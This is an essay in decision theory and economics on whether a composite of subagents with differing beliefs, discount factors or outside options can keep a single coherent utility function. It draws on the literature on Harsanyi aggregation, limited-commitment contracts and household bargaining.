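In Leonard Savage's standard theory of choice under uncertainty (1954), an agent has one probability measure and one utility function that is the same in every state. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, asked whether a group can satisfy Savage's axioms when all its members do and the group respects their unanimous preferences. Under the strong Pareto condition, it can only if the members have identical probabilities or identical utilities. Weaker Pareto conditions allow only dictatorial solutions. These results assume that the members' probabilities or utilities are independent of one another in a technical sense, and Mongin found exceptions when they aren't.

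In the rain example, the composite ranks "4/5 to A, 1/5 to B" above an equal split when it's wet and below one when it's dry. This conflicts with Savage's theory, which requires the same ranking of outcomes in both kinds of weather.

One response is to require the group to respect unanimity in fewer cases. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two men who agree to fight a duel. Each gives winning a utility of 1, no duel 0 and losing −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. Both prefer the duel, but only because at least one of them is badly mistaken about his chances. Gilboa and colleagues therefore require the group to respect unanimity only between options whose outcomes have probabilities that everyone agrees on. They prove that a group meets this requirement exactly when its utility function is a linear combination of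 the members' utility functions and its probability measure is a linear combination of theirs.

If A and B adopted this approach with equal coefficients, their composite would assign rain a probability of 50% and always split the good equally. It would have a clear belief and fixed weights, but it would turn down the bet, leaving each subagent with an expected utility of −0.69 instead of −0.50.

Whether this is a good trade depends on what the Pareto condition is for. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015, written in 1997) argues that unanimous preference carries no authority when it is spurious, meaning that the members have conflicting reasons for it. His argument concerns an observer judging what is best for a society. He separates this from the democratic principle that a decision is legitimate because the people made it, and doubts that spurious agreement is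 enough reason to question that principle. Subagents writing a contract seem closer to the democratic case. They have no observer over them, and if both want to bet, it isn't clear who would stop them. So bets in which each side thinks the other is wrong are hard to rule out for this kind of composite, and its weights are likely to keep shifting.

Simply averaging beliefs also causes a problem. In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) gives a version of the duel in which both gentlemen learn that the second has no superior weapon. Beforehand, their average probabilities are 0.5 that the first man is stronger, 0.1 that the second is, and 0.4 that the second has the better weapon. Updating these averages by Bayes' rule raises the first to 0.83. But if the gentlemen update separately and the group averages again, the result is 0.72, and the group still opposes a duel that it should now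 favour. Dietrich points out that outsiders could exploit such a group. He also proves that, under a minimal Pareto condition and continuity, a group updates correctly only if it combines utilities linearly and beliefs by a weighted geometric average.

Dietrich's proof assumes that the group's preferences depend only on its members' current preferences. Fixed weights cause the incoherence in this example, and a group with a memory can also avoid it by moving them. The first gentleman gave the news a probability of 0.9 and the second gave it 0.3, so Critch's rule would change the weights on their beliefs from 1:1 to 3:1. The new average is then 0.75 × 0.94 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.83, as Bayes' rule requires.

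### Subagents who differ in patience

Now suppose A and B agree about everything that will happen but discount the future differently. A multiplies utility by 0.9 for each period of delay, and B multiplies it by 0.5. They again split one unit in each period, with log utility and initial weights of 1:1.

Equal shares in every period would be wasteful. B could take a crumb from A now and give back 1.5 crumbs next period. Both would gain, because the repayment is worth less than a crumb today to B (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75) and more than a crumb today to A (1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35). An efficient plan includes all such loans from the start.

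In the objective, A's utility in period t has the coefficient μ_A·0.9ᵗ and B's has μ_B·0.5ᵗ. The ratio of effective weights therefore grows by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 each period:

| Periods elapsed | Effective weights (A:B) | A's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.8:1 | 64% |
| 2 | 3.24:1 | 76% |
| 3 | 5.83:1 | 85% |

B's share keeps shrinking towards zero. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Pakhnin, 2021) surveys models in which this happens to everyone except the most patient member, however small the difference in patience. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the ratio would take more than 400 periods to reach 100:1. Such a plan relies heavily on full commitment, since B will eventually have very little reason to stay.

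### Is such a group time-inconsistent?

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, argue that groups like this one can't avoid inconsistency. In their example, Constantine has a discount factor of 0.5 and Patience has one of 0.8, and they choose by adding up their utilities. Ten units of utility each today total 20, and fifteen each tomorrow total 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the ten. If both options are a day further away, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they prefer to wait for the fifteen.

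Their theorem covers far more than sums of members' utilities. It applies when members with different discount factors choose a common stream of consumption and a smooth collective utility function ranks the streams. If this function respects unanimity and is time-consistent in their sense, it must follow a single member's preferences. Their definition of consistency requires the group to have one constant discount factor, so the proof has to show that a compromise factor conflicts with unanimity. In their example, utility is linear, the members have factors of 0 and 1, and the group uses 1/2. Starting from equal consumption in three periods, a change adds one unit in the first period, removes six in the second and adds six in the third. The member with a factor of 0 cares only about the first period and gains one unit. The member with a factor of 1 weights all periods equally and also gains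 one. With a factor of 1/2, the group values the change at 1 − 3 + 1.5 = −0.5, so it rejects a change that both members want.

Jackson and Yariv also ran laboratory experiments in which one subject acted as a planner for others. To control the others' patience, they used coloured tokens in place of real delays. A blue token represented consumption now and paid its recipient one cent. A red token represented consumption in the next period and paid the recipient's assigned discount factor in cents, and a grey one paid the square of that factor. For example, a planner might choose whether everybody received 105 blue tokens or 160 red ones. Three quarters of the planners showed a present bias, becoming more patient when both options lay further in the future, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent. About a third chose as if they were only adding up payoffs, while the rest also seemed to care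 about inequality.

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, reply that this definition of consistency combines separate properties:

- Time consistency: if the group prefers one plan to another today, and both start in the same way, it still prefers the rest of that plan tomorrow.
- Time invariance: the group ranks future streams in the same way at every date.
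- Stationarity: at a given date, delaying two streams by one period and putting the same consumption in front of both leaves their order unchanged.

Any two of stationarity, time consistency and time invariance imply the third. A group that takes account of members with different discount factors can't be stationary, so it must give up time consistency or time invariance. Jackson and Yariv assume time invariance, so their group must be time-inconsistent. They acknowledge in a footnote that their concept of time consistency resembles the usual one, that a group doesn't overturn its plans, when the group evaluates streams the same way in each period.

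Millner and Heal prove that a weighted sum of the members' utilities is time-consistent exactly when each member's weight is multiplied by that member's discount factor every period. For example, Constantine and Patience today prefer fifteen units the day after tomorrow to ten tomorrow. If they keep their weights at 1:1 tomorrow, they will compare 20 with 19.5, change their minds, and take the ten. If they instead multiply the weights by their discount factors, giving 0.5:0.8, they will compare 10 × 1.3 = 13 with 15 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 13.35 and wait for the fifteen.

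This reply seems right to me about coherence, though it doesn't refute the theorem, which still rules out a single undated ranking. It also means that the planners' choices in the experiment are evidence against stationarity, not against consistency over time, because they chose once between fixed streams and nobody gave them the first period's outcome and asked them to choose again. Millner and Heal find some support for moving weights in a study of household consumption by Adams and colleagues. Adams and colleagues rejected a model with a single shared discount factor but could explain much of the behaviour with weights that shift with the date.

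Moving weights can also be fairer. Millner and Heal imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner with time-invariant preferences would give some of Bertha's savings to Ada, because the past no longer counts. A time-consistent planner would leave them alone. Millner and Heal think time invariance is more plausible for successive generations, where each new group decides for itself and earlier groups have no say. A composite whose subagents persist is more like the twins, though one whose subagents are a person's successive selves may be more like the generations.

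### Telling the sources of movement apart

Differences in patience change the ratio of weights by the same factor every period, whatever happens. Differences in belief change it only when the subagents observe something they had given different probabilities, and neither subagent expects the change to go against it. In the rain example, B's probabilities imply that the ratio of A's weight to B's will be 4 with probability 0.2 and 1/4 with probability 0.8, which averages 1, the starting ratio. In both cases the subagents carry out the plan that their initial weights selected, with no constraint on what they could promise.

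When a participation constraint binds, the ratio of weights moves just far enough to keep a subagent from leaving, and the initial weights still define the objective. If the subagents instead bargain again, they drop the old plan and set new weights from their current positions. This changes the objective, and they may abandon something they both wanted at the start.

Several of these can operate at once. Suppose that A and B make their bet on the weather, but either can leave just before the split and get as much utility as from a 1/3 share. After rain, the bet would give B only 1/5, so B would leave. The best self-enforcing plan gives B 1/3 after rain and A 1/3 when it's dry. Each then has an expected utility of about −0.54, which is worse than under the full bet but still better than under an equal split. The disagreement alone would move the weights to 4:1 after rain, but B's option to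 leave limits them to 2:1. The ratio was also 2:1 in the three-period example, without any disagreement.

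## Which of Harsanyi's assumptions does the composite break?

When subagents share their beliefs and discount the future equally, only participation constraints can move the weights. Harsanyi's premises are that the subagents obey the four axioms, that the composite obeys them too, and that the composite respects unanimous preference. The first premise holds because each subagent still ranks plans by expected utility. Whether the composite satisfies the other two depends on when we judge it, and on whether we count a participation constraint as part of its preferences or as a limit on its options.

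### On the day of the agreement

The composite breaks none of Harsanyi's assumptions when judged ex ante, before any uncertainty resolves. It ranks every plan by μ1·U1 + μ2·U2, including plans that its subagents couldn't sustain. Any sum of expected utilities with fixed positive weights satisfies the four axioms and respects unanimity. The participation constraints limit which plans the composite can choose, but they don't change how it ranks them.

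In the Saturday case with outside options of 2, both subagents and the composite prefer the plan worth (5, 5) to the plan worth (4, 4). The composite settles for (4, 4) because the better plan isn't self-enforcing. This doesn't violate any axiom, just as someone who would rather fly doesn't violate one by taking the train when the airport is shut.

All this takes the initial weights as given. A stronger claim is that every constrained-efficient plan maximizes some weighted sum of utilities over the self-enforcing plans, however the subagents arrived at it. By the supporting-hyperplane result, this holds if the set of self-enforcing plans is convex. Ligon and colleagues prove convexity for their two households by averaging. Given two self-enforcing plans, they construct a third in which the households transfer, after each history, the average of the two amounts. Because utility is concave,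 the utility of an average amount is at least the average of the two utilities. So after every history, each household does at least as well as the average of the two original plans. Both of those plans give it at least its outside option, so the new plan does too and is self-enforcing.

The three-period example shows this. With log utility, A stays in period 2 if its shares in periods 2 and 3 multiply to at least 4/9. Shares of 2/3 and 2/3 exactly meet this threshold, as do shares of 8/9 and 1/2. Averaging the two pairs period by period gives shares of 7/9 and 7/12, which multiply to 49/108. This is more than 4/9, or 48/108, so A strictly prefers to stay.

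This proof needs concave utility and outside options that don't depend on the plan. The second condition can easily fail, because a plan that lets a subagent build up savings also makes it easier for that subagent to live alone. Ligon and colleagues note that the ability to store goods can leave households worse off.

Cole, Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Coalition-Proof Risk Sharing Under Frictions*, study a case in which the outside option contains the plan itself. Members of a large group insure one another against low income. Those with high incomes can leave together, keep that period's contributions, and try to start the same arrangement among themselves. They succeed with probability π, and otherwise they have no insurance from then on. A tempted member's outside option is therefore

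(1 − β)·u(income now) + β·[π·(value of the plan at its start) + (1 − π)·(value of no insurance)].

Averaging two plans can now do harm. Suppose the plans have the same value at the start and treat a tempted member identically from the moment of temptation, but differ after other histories. Averaging them smooths consumption after those other histories, which makes a fresh start more valuable but doesn't change the value of staying. If the member was only just willing to stay under each plan, it will leave under the average.

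Cole and colleagues find that the best plan may include deliberate waste. In their example, members with high incomes give something up in the first period and nobody receives it. This makes starting the arrangement again less attractive, which discourages members from leaving to start their own. Subagents that can break away together and form a smaller composite are in a similar position to these members.

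Without convexity, an efficient plan may not maximize any weighted sum of the subagents' utilities. Suppose that only three plans are self-enforcing, worth (6, 0), (0, 6) and (2, 2). None of them is better than another for both subagents. But whatever the weights, at least one of (6, 0) and (0, 6) has a higher weighted sum than (2, 2). If the subagents can toss a coin between the first two plans before they start, each expects 3, so (2, 2) is no longer efficient.

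Bloise and Siconolfi (2021), in *A Negishi Approach to Recursive Contracts*, prove a general result of this kind. Maximizing weighted sums recovers the efficient frontier exactly in convex problems, and does so in other problems once the plan can depend on a random signal that everyone observes. But they acknowledge that adding the signal can alter the incentives that the problem was about. In their example, two identical members share one unit per period, the utility of a share is its square, and the plan may never promise either member a worse future than the other. Without the signal, they have to split the unit equally from the second period on, which is worth 1/4 to each per period. Tossing a coin for the whole unit is worth 1/2 to each on average, but it meets the condition on futures only until the coin lands.

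### After the agreement

In period 3 of the three-period example, the composite acts on weights of 2:1 if A had an outside option in period 2, and on weights of 1:1 if A didn't. Each pair of weights gives a ranking of period-3 lotteries that satisfies all four axioms and respects unanimity, so Harsanyi's premises hold on each branch separately.

The composite doesn't have one ranking of period-3 divisions that covers both branches, unless its utility function can also depend on the history. This breaks none of Harsanyi's premises, because his theorem concerns a single ranking and doesn't cover whether that ranking changes after new events. But the composite's ranking of its remaining options depends on what has happened so far, whereas people usually expect a single agent with stable tastes to keep the same ranking.

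The composite still respects unanimity as time passes. Ligon and colleagues show that an efficient plan must remain efficient after every history. If another self-enforcing continuation were better for one household and no worse for the other, switching to it would also make both at least as willing to stay in earlier periods, so the original plan could have included it from the start. This argument relies on both households seeing everything that happens. Bloise and Siconolfi find that when members have private information, a plan can be efficient at the start and inefficient later.

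A threat keeps the households together. If either breaks the agreement, they never insure each other again, even though both would gain by starting afresh. A composite that carried out this threat would reject something both its subagents want. But an efficient plan gives neither household a reason to break the agreement, so the threat isn't carried out. For cases where lost insurance is the only penalty, Ligon and colleagues also describe a replacement for the threat. After a breach, the households switch to whichever efficient plan is worst for the one that broke the agreement. That household gets only what it could get alone, and the other has no reason to renegotiate because it does as well as it can under any self-enforcing plan.

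If the composite returned to its original weights once A's outside option had gone, A would demand more in period 2, as before. If A's share in period 3 is s, it needs a share of 4/(9s) in period 2 to be willing to stay. The table compares four choices of period-3 weights on the branch where the option appears.

| Weights in period 3 (A:B) | A's share in period 3 | A's share in period 2 | B's utility over both periods |
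|---|---|---|---|
| 3:1 | 0.75 | 0.59 | −2.28 |
| 2:1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | −2.20 |
| 3:2 | 0.60 | 0.74 | −2.27 |
| 1:1 | 0.50 | 0.89 | −2.89 |

A is equally well off in every row. B does best when the weights stay at 2:1. It loses the most from a complete return to 1:1 and much less from a partial return. But if the weights fell below 4:5, A would need more than the whole unit in period 2 to stay, which is impossible. A composite that started at 1:2 and always returned to those weights would therefore lose A.

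The option appears half the time. Resetting the weights to 1:1 lowers B's expected utility as of period 1 from −2.48 to −2.83 and leaves A's at −1.79. So a composite that wants to avoid hurting B without helping A has to carry its new weights forward. Ligon and colleagues explain the loss by noting that the households can't trade claims on future consumption for consumption today if the ratio always returns to where it started.

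Brendon and Ellison (2017) present a respectable case for the other side in *Time-Consistently Undominated Policies*, which discusses governments whose promises affect what people do now. Economists usually recommend the plan that is best as judged in the first period, and they collect several doubts about this practice. The economist Lars Svensson asked, "What is special about date zero?" And in some models of social insurance, the initially optimal plan eventually drives almost everyone's consumption towards zero.

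They show that policymakers at that date and every later date would generally consider the long-run part of such a plan worse than some feasible alternative. They propose a weaker standard that a policy can meet in every period. It excludes a policy if another delivers the same promises more efficiently, or if policymakers at every date from then on would prefer another. A policy that meets this standard need not be the best one at any date.

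Suppose a judge in the three-period example always gives A and B equal weight. In period 2, while A can still leave, the judge prefers the plan that gives A two thirds in periods 2 and 3, because its total utility is −3.01, compared with −3.70 if the weights return to 1:1 in period 3. In period 3, after the plan has kept A from leaving, the judge prefers an equal split, which has a total of −1.39, to giving A two thirds, which has a total of −1.50.

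The objection matters if somebody in period 3 has a view that counts separately from A's and B's. A government might have one. So might a mind with preferences that it doesn't hold on behalf of any part, and Hänni thinks such a mind is possible. But a composite that consists only of A, B and their agreement has no separate view, so it has no reason to switch.

### A minimum for B

The composite seems most likely to break independence. Suppose it can choose X, worth 1 to A and 0 to B, or Y, worth 0 to A and 1 to B. The weights are 2:1 in A's favour, but B will leave unless it expects at least 0.6, and if B leaves, A gets nothing. If B were certain to stay, the composite would choose X. Because B might leave, the composite's best option is M, a lottery that gives Y with probability 0.6 and X with probability 0.4.

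If there is also an 80% chance that a windfall, worth 1 to B and 0 to A, replaces X or Y, the composite's choice between X and Y matters only in the other 20% of cases. The windfall already gives B an expected utility of 0.8, so the composite can and does pick X for certain when the windfall doesn't arrive.

This looks like a plain violation of independence. The composite chooses M over X, but when we mix each with the same 80% chance of the windfall, it chooses the mixture that contains X.

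The independence violation disappears if we treat the constraint as a limit on which options are available. In the composite's weighted sum, X scores 2 and M scores 1.4. With the windfall added, the mixture containing X scores 1.2 and the one containing M scores 1.08. X scores higher both times, as independence requires. The composite doesn't choose X in the first problem because B would leave, which makes X unavailable until the windfall is added.

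Alternatively, the constraint might be part of the composite's preferences. The subagents may have agreed that B should get at least 0.6 because this is fair, and the composite may rank every lottery that meets the minimum above every lottery that doesn't. It then really does prefer M to X, and it violates independence. It also violates continuity. M ranks above Y, and Y ranks above X, so continuity requires some mixture of M and X to be exactly as good as Y. But any mixture with even a small chance of X gives B less than 0.6 and so ranks below Y, while M itself ranks above Y. The composite still satisfies completeness, transitivity and respect for unanimity.

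The two readings predict different behaviour if B loses its outside option. A composite that chose M only because X was unavailable would switch to X, while one that cared about fairness would stay with M. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of agents, uses the example of a couple to defend such preferences for fairness. For a constrained-efficient composite, the menu reading is correct by construction, since the minimum comes from what B could get by leaving. But if B's outside option never changes, an outside observer who doesn't know this can't tell from choices among these lotteries whether the composite is unable or unwilling to choose X.

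It also matters when B can leave. Once B learns that the windfall hasn't come, it faces X for certain and expects 0. If it can still leave and get 0.6, it will. *Recursive Contracts, Lotteries and Weakly Concave Pareto Sets* (Cole and Kubler, 2011) uses both early and late constraints in one model. The early constraint has to hold before anybody knows the state or the action, and the late one has to hold after every action that a lottery might select. Here is what the composite does under three assumptions about when B can last leave.

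| B's last chance to leave | Choice with no windfall possible | Choice after a possible windfall fails to come |
|---|---|---|
| Before any uncertainty resolves | Y with probability 0.6 | X for certain |
| After news of the windfall, before the lottery between X and Y | Y with probability 0.6 | Y with probability 0.6 |
| After that lottery | Y for certain | Y for certain |

The composite reverses its choice only in the top row. An early constraint applies to B's total expectation, so what B gets on one branch affects what it must get on the others. If B can still leave after learning whether the windfall came, the composite has to satisfy B on each branch separately, and a windfall that might have come makes no difference. Subagents that can leave at any time therefore cause fewer apparent violations of independence than subagents that can leave only at the beginning, but the composite also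 gains less. With the possible windfall, the plans in the three rows have weighted sums of 1.2, 1.08 and 1.

### When every division scores the same

When the composite chooses M, the multiplier on B's constraint is 1, which raises B's effective weight from 1 to 2. With effective weights of 2:2, X, Y and every lottery between them have the same weighted sum. The composite still picks M every time, so the effective weights don't fully explain its choice. The same thing happened at the desk on the wet Saturday.

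Linear utility makes such ties common. Suppose that Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get. A composite that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities gives all the cake to whoever has the higher weight. If the weights are equal, it is indifferent between all divisions. Some agent theorists doubt for this reason that rational agents would merge by adding up their utilities. Neither Alice nor Bob would agree to have the lower weight and get no cake, and with equal weights the slightest incentive could move the whole cake from one to the other. They could toss a coin, but an expected-utility maximizer never strictly prefers a lottery to both of its prizes, and whoever lost the toss would want to back out.

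Defenders of weighted sums reply that someone with truly linear utility doesn't mind gambling. Suppose Alice and Bob have two hours for baking each day. Each day, one of them wants a kind of cake that takes one hour and the other wants a kind that takes two, and each is equally likely to want the quicker kind. If they always divide the time equally, each expects 0.75 of a cake per day. A composite with equal weights spends both hours on the quicker kind, so each expects one cake per day. One of them gets nothing each day, but both prefer this arrangement beforehand.

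The defenders also appeal to the supporting-hyperplane result, by which any Pareto-efficient merger maximizes some weighted sum. If the frontier is curved at the chosen point, the weights determine the division. If it is flat there, Alice and Bob can toss a coin to decide which of two weighted sums their composite will maximize. The composite only has to be indifferent between tossing the coin and not tossing it. Flat stretches may be rare in practice, since most people's tastes show diminishing returns.

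These replies refute the claim that linear utilities make a weighted sum unworkable. They don't deal with the loser who backs out, because they assume that Alice and Bob can make binding agreements. If they can't, a further problem is that a composite that stores only its weights may have no record of what it owes each of them when options tie.

Cole and Kubler demonstrate the problem with a two-period example, which we can think of as a debt. The debtor must pay at least 1 in total over two dates, can pay at most 1 on each date, and wants to pay as little as possible. The multiplier on the debt is 1, so on the second date each unit paid is worth exactly what it costs, and any payment between 0 and 1 seems equally good. But if the debtor paid 1/2 on the first date, paying nothing on the second breaks the constraint and paying 1 is wasteful. The correct payment is 1/2, which the debtor can't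 work out from the multiplier alone.

Over many periods, the same mistake leads the composite to promise something it never delivers. In Marimon and Werner's partnership, where utility is linear, the planner can therefore end up giving one partner everything forever. Suppose output is 1 per period and the discount factor is 0.9, so the discounted value of all output is 10. Suppose also that partner 2 will leave unless it always expects at least 5, and that partner 1 starts with the higher weight. Partner 2's constraint immediately raises its weight to equal partner 1's, and the weights never change again.

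The planner can then give partner 2 nothing today if it promises 5.56 from tomorrow on, since 0.9 × 5.56 is about 5. Tomorrow, a planner that remembers only the equal weights can give nothing again and promise 5.56 from the day after. Each step maximizes the weighted sum and seems to satisfy partner 2, but partner 2 never receives anything. A planner that also remembers the promise can still delay, but what it owes grows to 6.17, then 6.86, and reaches about 9.41 after six periods of giving nothing. A seventh would raise it above 10, which is more than there is to give, so the planner has to start giving partner 2 something.

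The record can be short. With one principal and one agent, Cole and Kubler only need to add to the weights which end of the flat stretch the agent is at. After each period, a lottery picks either the end that is better for the agent or the one that is worse, with probabilities that make the agent's expected utility equal to what the principal promised. If the agent can leave after the draw, neither end may give the agent less than its outside option.

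Bloise and Siconolfi propose recording shares of welfare instead of weights. The composite then looks for a point where the members' utilities are in those proportions, and a flat stretch can contain only one such point. The method requires a function that depends on whichever member is worst off relative to its share. Ranking lotteries by this function would violate independence, as the fair-sounding rule did in the original Saturday example, but using it to remember promises doesn't commit the composite to ranking lotteries that way.

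The participation constraint also makes the composite harder to sway than the cake objection suggests. Suppose somebody offers A a bonus of 0.1 if the composite chooses X. A composite with fixed weights of 1:1 that was indifferent between X and Y would now always choose X. A composite with initial weights of 2:1 that must give B an expected utility of at least 0.6 would still choose Y with probability 0.6. The multiplier on B's constraint would rise from 1 to 1.2, changing the effective weights from 2:2 to 2:2.2.

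## Does counting history as part of the outcome restore a single utility function?

In the three-period example, A gets two thirds in period 3 if it had an outside option in period 2, and half if it didn't. A utility function defined only over period-3 divisions can't account for both choices. But if we count "A gets two thirds after having had a good outside option" and "A gets two thirds without ever having had one" as different outcomes, the composite can value them differently, and its choices on the two branches no longer conflict.

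### Writing the option into the outcome

Let a and b be the shares of A and B. Give each period's division the utility 2·ln a + ln b if the option has appeared, and ln a + ln b otherwise. A composite that maximizes the expected total of these utilities, with no participation constraints at all, gives A half on one branch and two thirds on the other. These are the choices of the best self-enforcing plan. (The same device, with the weather in place of the option, gave one utility function to the subagents who disagreed about rain.)

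But the new function violates Pareto indifference, so it isn't the one that Harsanyi's theorem promises. Compare two ways of dividing the unit in period 3. In the first, A gets two thirds if the option appeared and half if it didn't. The second swaps those shares. The option appears half the time, so under either arrangement A has an even chance of two thirds or a half, and B has an even chance of a third or a half. If they care only about their own shares, both are indifferent between the arrangements, but the new utility function scores the first about 0.14 higher. Rescaling the utilities on one branch doesn't remove the violation, because the function ranks two thirds for A above a half on one branch and below it on the other.

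Under its initial weights, the composite is also indifferent between these two divisions of period 3. It chooses the first because it would take more to keep A in period 2 if the composite promised A only half after the option appears. The redescribed utility function represents this constraint as a preference.

A utility function that counts history as part of the outcome also fits only one planning problem at a time. Suppose period 3 has an even chance of bringing two units to divide instead of one, and A's option is worth the same as before. A will now stay for a smaller share, since it may be a share of two units. The lowest constant share that keeps A is about 56%, so the effective weights are about 1.28:1 instead of 2:1. If only one unit arrives after all, the events outside the composite's control are the same as in the original example, yet A gets 56% instead of 67%. To cover both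 problems with one function, we would have to include the odds A faced in the outcome. Expected-utility theory normally keeps odds out of outcomes, since it is meant to explain how an agent values odds.

### A coin toss between two claimants

The idea that a group might care how an outcome came about goes back to the economist Peter Diamond's 1967 objection to Harsanyi. Epstein and Segal recount it in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (1992). A government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens. It can give the good to the first citizen or toss a fair coin for it. If the government is indifferent about who ends up with the good, independence requires it to be indifferent between these two options as well. Many people would prefer the toss, because it gives both citizens a chance.

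Mark Machina, an economist who studies choice under risk, gave a family version of this example in 1989. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and she would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin points out that his mother prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat, so she should toss again. She replies that he has had his chance.

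Benjamin's argument assumes that only what can still happen should matter. On that assumption, anyone who violates independence will sometimes want to abandon their plans, and the mother would keep tossing the coin forever. Machina rejected the assumption. A person who takes into account the risks they have already borne can violate independence and still carry out their original plan.

The philosopher John Broome preferred to keep independence and redefine the outcomes. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), he proposed that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. By this test, going without a treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from going without because your mother picked your sister, but going without on a Tuesday is presumably the same outcome as going without on a Wednesday.

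Under this rule, A's former outside option might count. A gave up the option because the plan promised it two thirds, and it seems rational to care about honouring a promise. But the rule makes coherence depend on a prior judgement about which preferences are rational. Someone who thinks that only the shares matter will say that the two outcomes are the same and that the composite's preferences contradict each other.

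Broome also treats unfairness as a harm to the person who suffers it. This makes the history part of that person's utility, so the group can care about fairness without violating Pareto indifference. The same approach would work for the composite only if A or B cared about the history for its own sake, and by the right amount, which is not stated in the example.

### A quadratic welfare function

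Epstein and Segal leave the outcomes alone and give up independence. They replace it with two conditions on the group, one that follows from independence and one that conflicts with it:

- If the group is indifferent between two lotteries, it is also indifferent between a 1/3–2/3 mixture of them and a 2/3–1/3 mixture, and likewise for other proportions.
- If the group is indifferent between two lotteries but one member prefers the first and another prefers the second, it strictly prefers an even mixture to either.

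With continuity and strong Pareto, these conditions hold exactly when the group ranks lotteries by a strictly increasing quadratic function of its members' expected utilities,

W = (the sum over i and j of a_ij·U_i·U_j) + (the sum over i of b_i·U_i),

which also has to favour averages over equally good extremes. For two people whom the group treats alike, one version is

W = λ·(U1² + U2²) + 2·U1·U2,

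where λ is at least 0 and less than 1. At λ = 1 this would be (U1 + U2)², which ranks lotteries just as the plain sum does. In Diamond's case, with λ = 1/2 and a utility of 1 for getting the good, giving it to one citizen scores 0.5 and the toss scores 0.75.

To avoid tossing forever, the group has to update the function. Suppose there was a probability α that events would lead to some other lottery, q, and they didn't. The new coefficient on member i's utility is

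[b_i + 2α·(the sum over j of a_ij·U_j(q))] / (1 − α),

and the a_ij stay the same. When the group starts out treating everyone alike, a member for whom the lost branch was better gets less weight from then on.

Epstein and Segal give an example in which two people share one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health is worth 10 to whoever gets it, one unit of money is worth 2, and two units are worth 3. Society maximizes the product of their expected utilities. The best plan tosses a coin for the health and gives each person one unit of money. If person 1 won and society applied the original product again, it would give person 1's money to person 2, because 10 × 3 is more than 12 × 2. The updated function, U1·U2 + 12·U1 + 2·U2, scores the original plan at 172 and the transfer at 156, so person 1 keeps the money.

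Epstein and Segal's group, like the composite, has weights that depend on its history, but the two sets of weights respond to different events. In the three-period example, A might get an outside option. On the branch where A doesn't get it, the composite splits the unit equally, because no constraint has bound. Epstein and Segal's group would give A less than half, because the branch that didn't happen was better for A than for B. Under limited commitment, a possibility that didn't happen affects the weights only if it affected what somebody needed in order to stay.

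### Is there any behaviour this would rule out?

If outcomes can include history without restriction, every agent maximizes expected utility. For any agent, we can list what it does after each history, then assign a utility of 1 to complete histories in which it does that and 0 to all the others. This works even for a composite that gives A two thirds in period 3 whenever the coin it tossed in period 2 was minted in an even year. Since no outcome ever comes up twice, we could never observe such an agent contradicting itself, and knowing that it is coherent wouldn't help us predict what it will do next.

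A milder version of the problem affects Epstein and Segal's theory, which doesn't specify when the history begins. In one of their examples, society must draft one of two people who differ only in eye colour. It could toss a coin, or it could always draft whoever has green eyes and argue that nature already held a fair lottery when it assigned eye colours. Both policies are compatible with their axioms. The choice depends on whether society now regards the two people's claims as equal, which they don't specify.

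The objection seems right about redescription by itself. Limited commitment is different because it restricts which histories can matter. Under its updating rule, the weights change only when a subagent would otherwise leave, and only by enough to keep it, so the year on the coin never matters. A composite could easily violate this rule.

The restrictions come from the participation constraints, and the utility function over histories adds no others. The restrictions rule out behavior only if an observer can tell, independently of the shifts in weights, when outside options improve. If we could make up a temptation after the fact to explain every shift, limited commitment would rule out nothing, just like unrestricted redescription. Economists who study married couples use wages as the independent evidence, assuming that a rise in one spouse's wage improves that spouse's prospects outside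 the marriage.

### Tests on couples

A couple is a composite of two people, and economists can observe each member's wages, working hours and sometimes spending. They compare three hypotheses. ("No commitment" means that the spouses bargain afresh in every period.)

| | Do current wage shocks affect the weights? | Do past wage shocks affect the current weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Full commitment | No | No |
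| No commitment | Yes | No |
| Limited commitment | Yes, if somebody would otherwise leave | Yes, through the weights carried forward |

*Household Intertemporal Behaviour* (Mazzocco, 2007) derives equations for how a couple's consumption changes over time. The equation for spouses who can't commit is the equation for spouses who can, plus extra terms, so Mazzocco could test for commitment by checking whether those terms matter. Using the US Consumer Expenditure Survey, Mazzocco strongly rejected full commitment. This result also counts against treating a couple as one agent with one utility function, because that model is a special case of the full-commitment model.

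The test is less informative about what couples do instead. In *Household Sharing and Commitment*, Lise and Yamada (2019) studied Japanese couples using data on each spouse's spending and use of time. When one spouse received good news about wages, the weights moved in that spouse's favour. Only large wage shocks had this effect, and the adjustment was twice as large in the year before a divorce. We would expect both patterns if the weights move only when a spouse is close to leaving.

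*Household Sharing and Commitment*, an early version of the work that Lise and Yamada presented in 2014, provided only weak evidence on small shocks. The survey began in 1993 with 1,500 women aged 24 to 34 and later added two younger groups. At the sample average, the wife's weight was about 0.61 times the husband's. The estimated effect of an unexpected change in relative wages was 0.254 (standard error 0.064) for shocks in the top or bottom quarter and 0.018 (standard error 0.234) for shocks in the middle half. The small shocks may therefore have had no effect, or the same effect as the large ones. Even a clear difference wouldn't settle the matter, because couples who find renegotiation unpleasant would also ignore small shocks.

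Belloc used the same Japanese survey to study inheritances and found that the consumption of the heir's partner fell. This is hard to explain with fixed weights, since the couple as a whole had become richer, but it could happen under limited commitment or no commitment.

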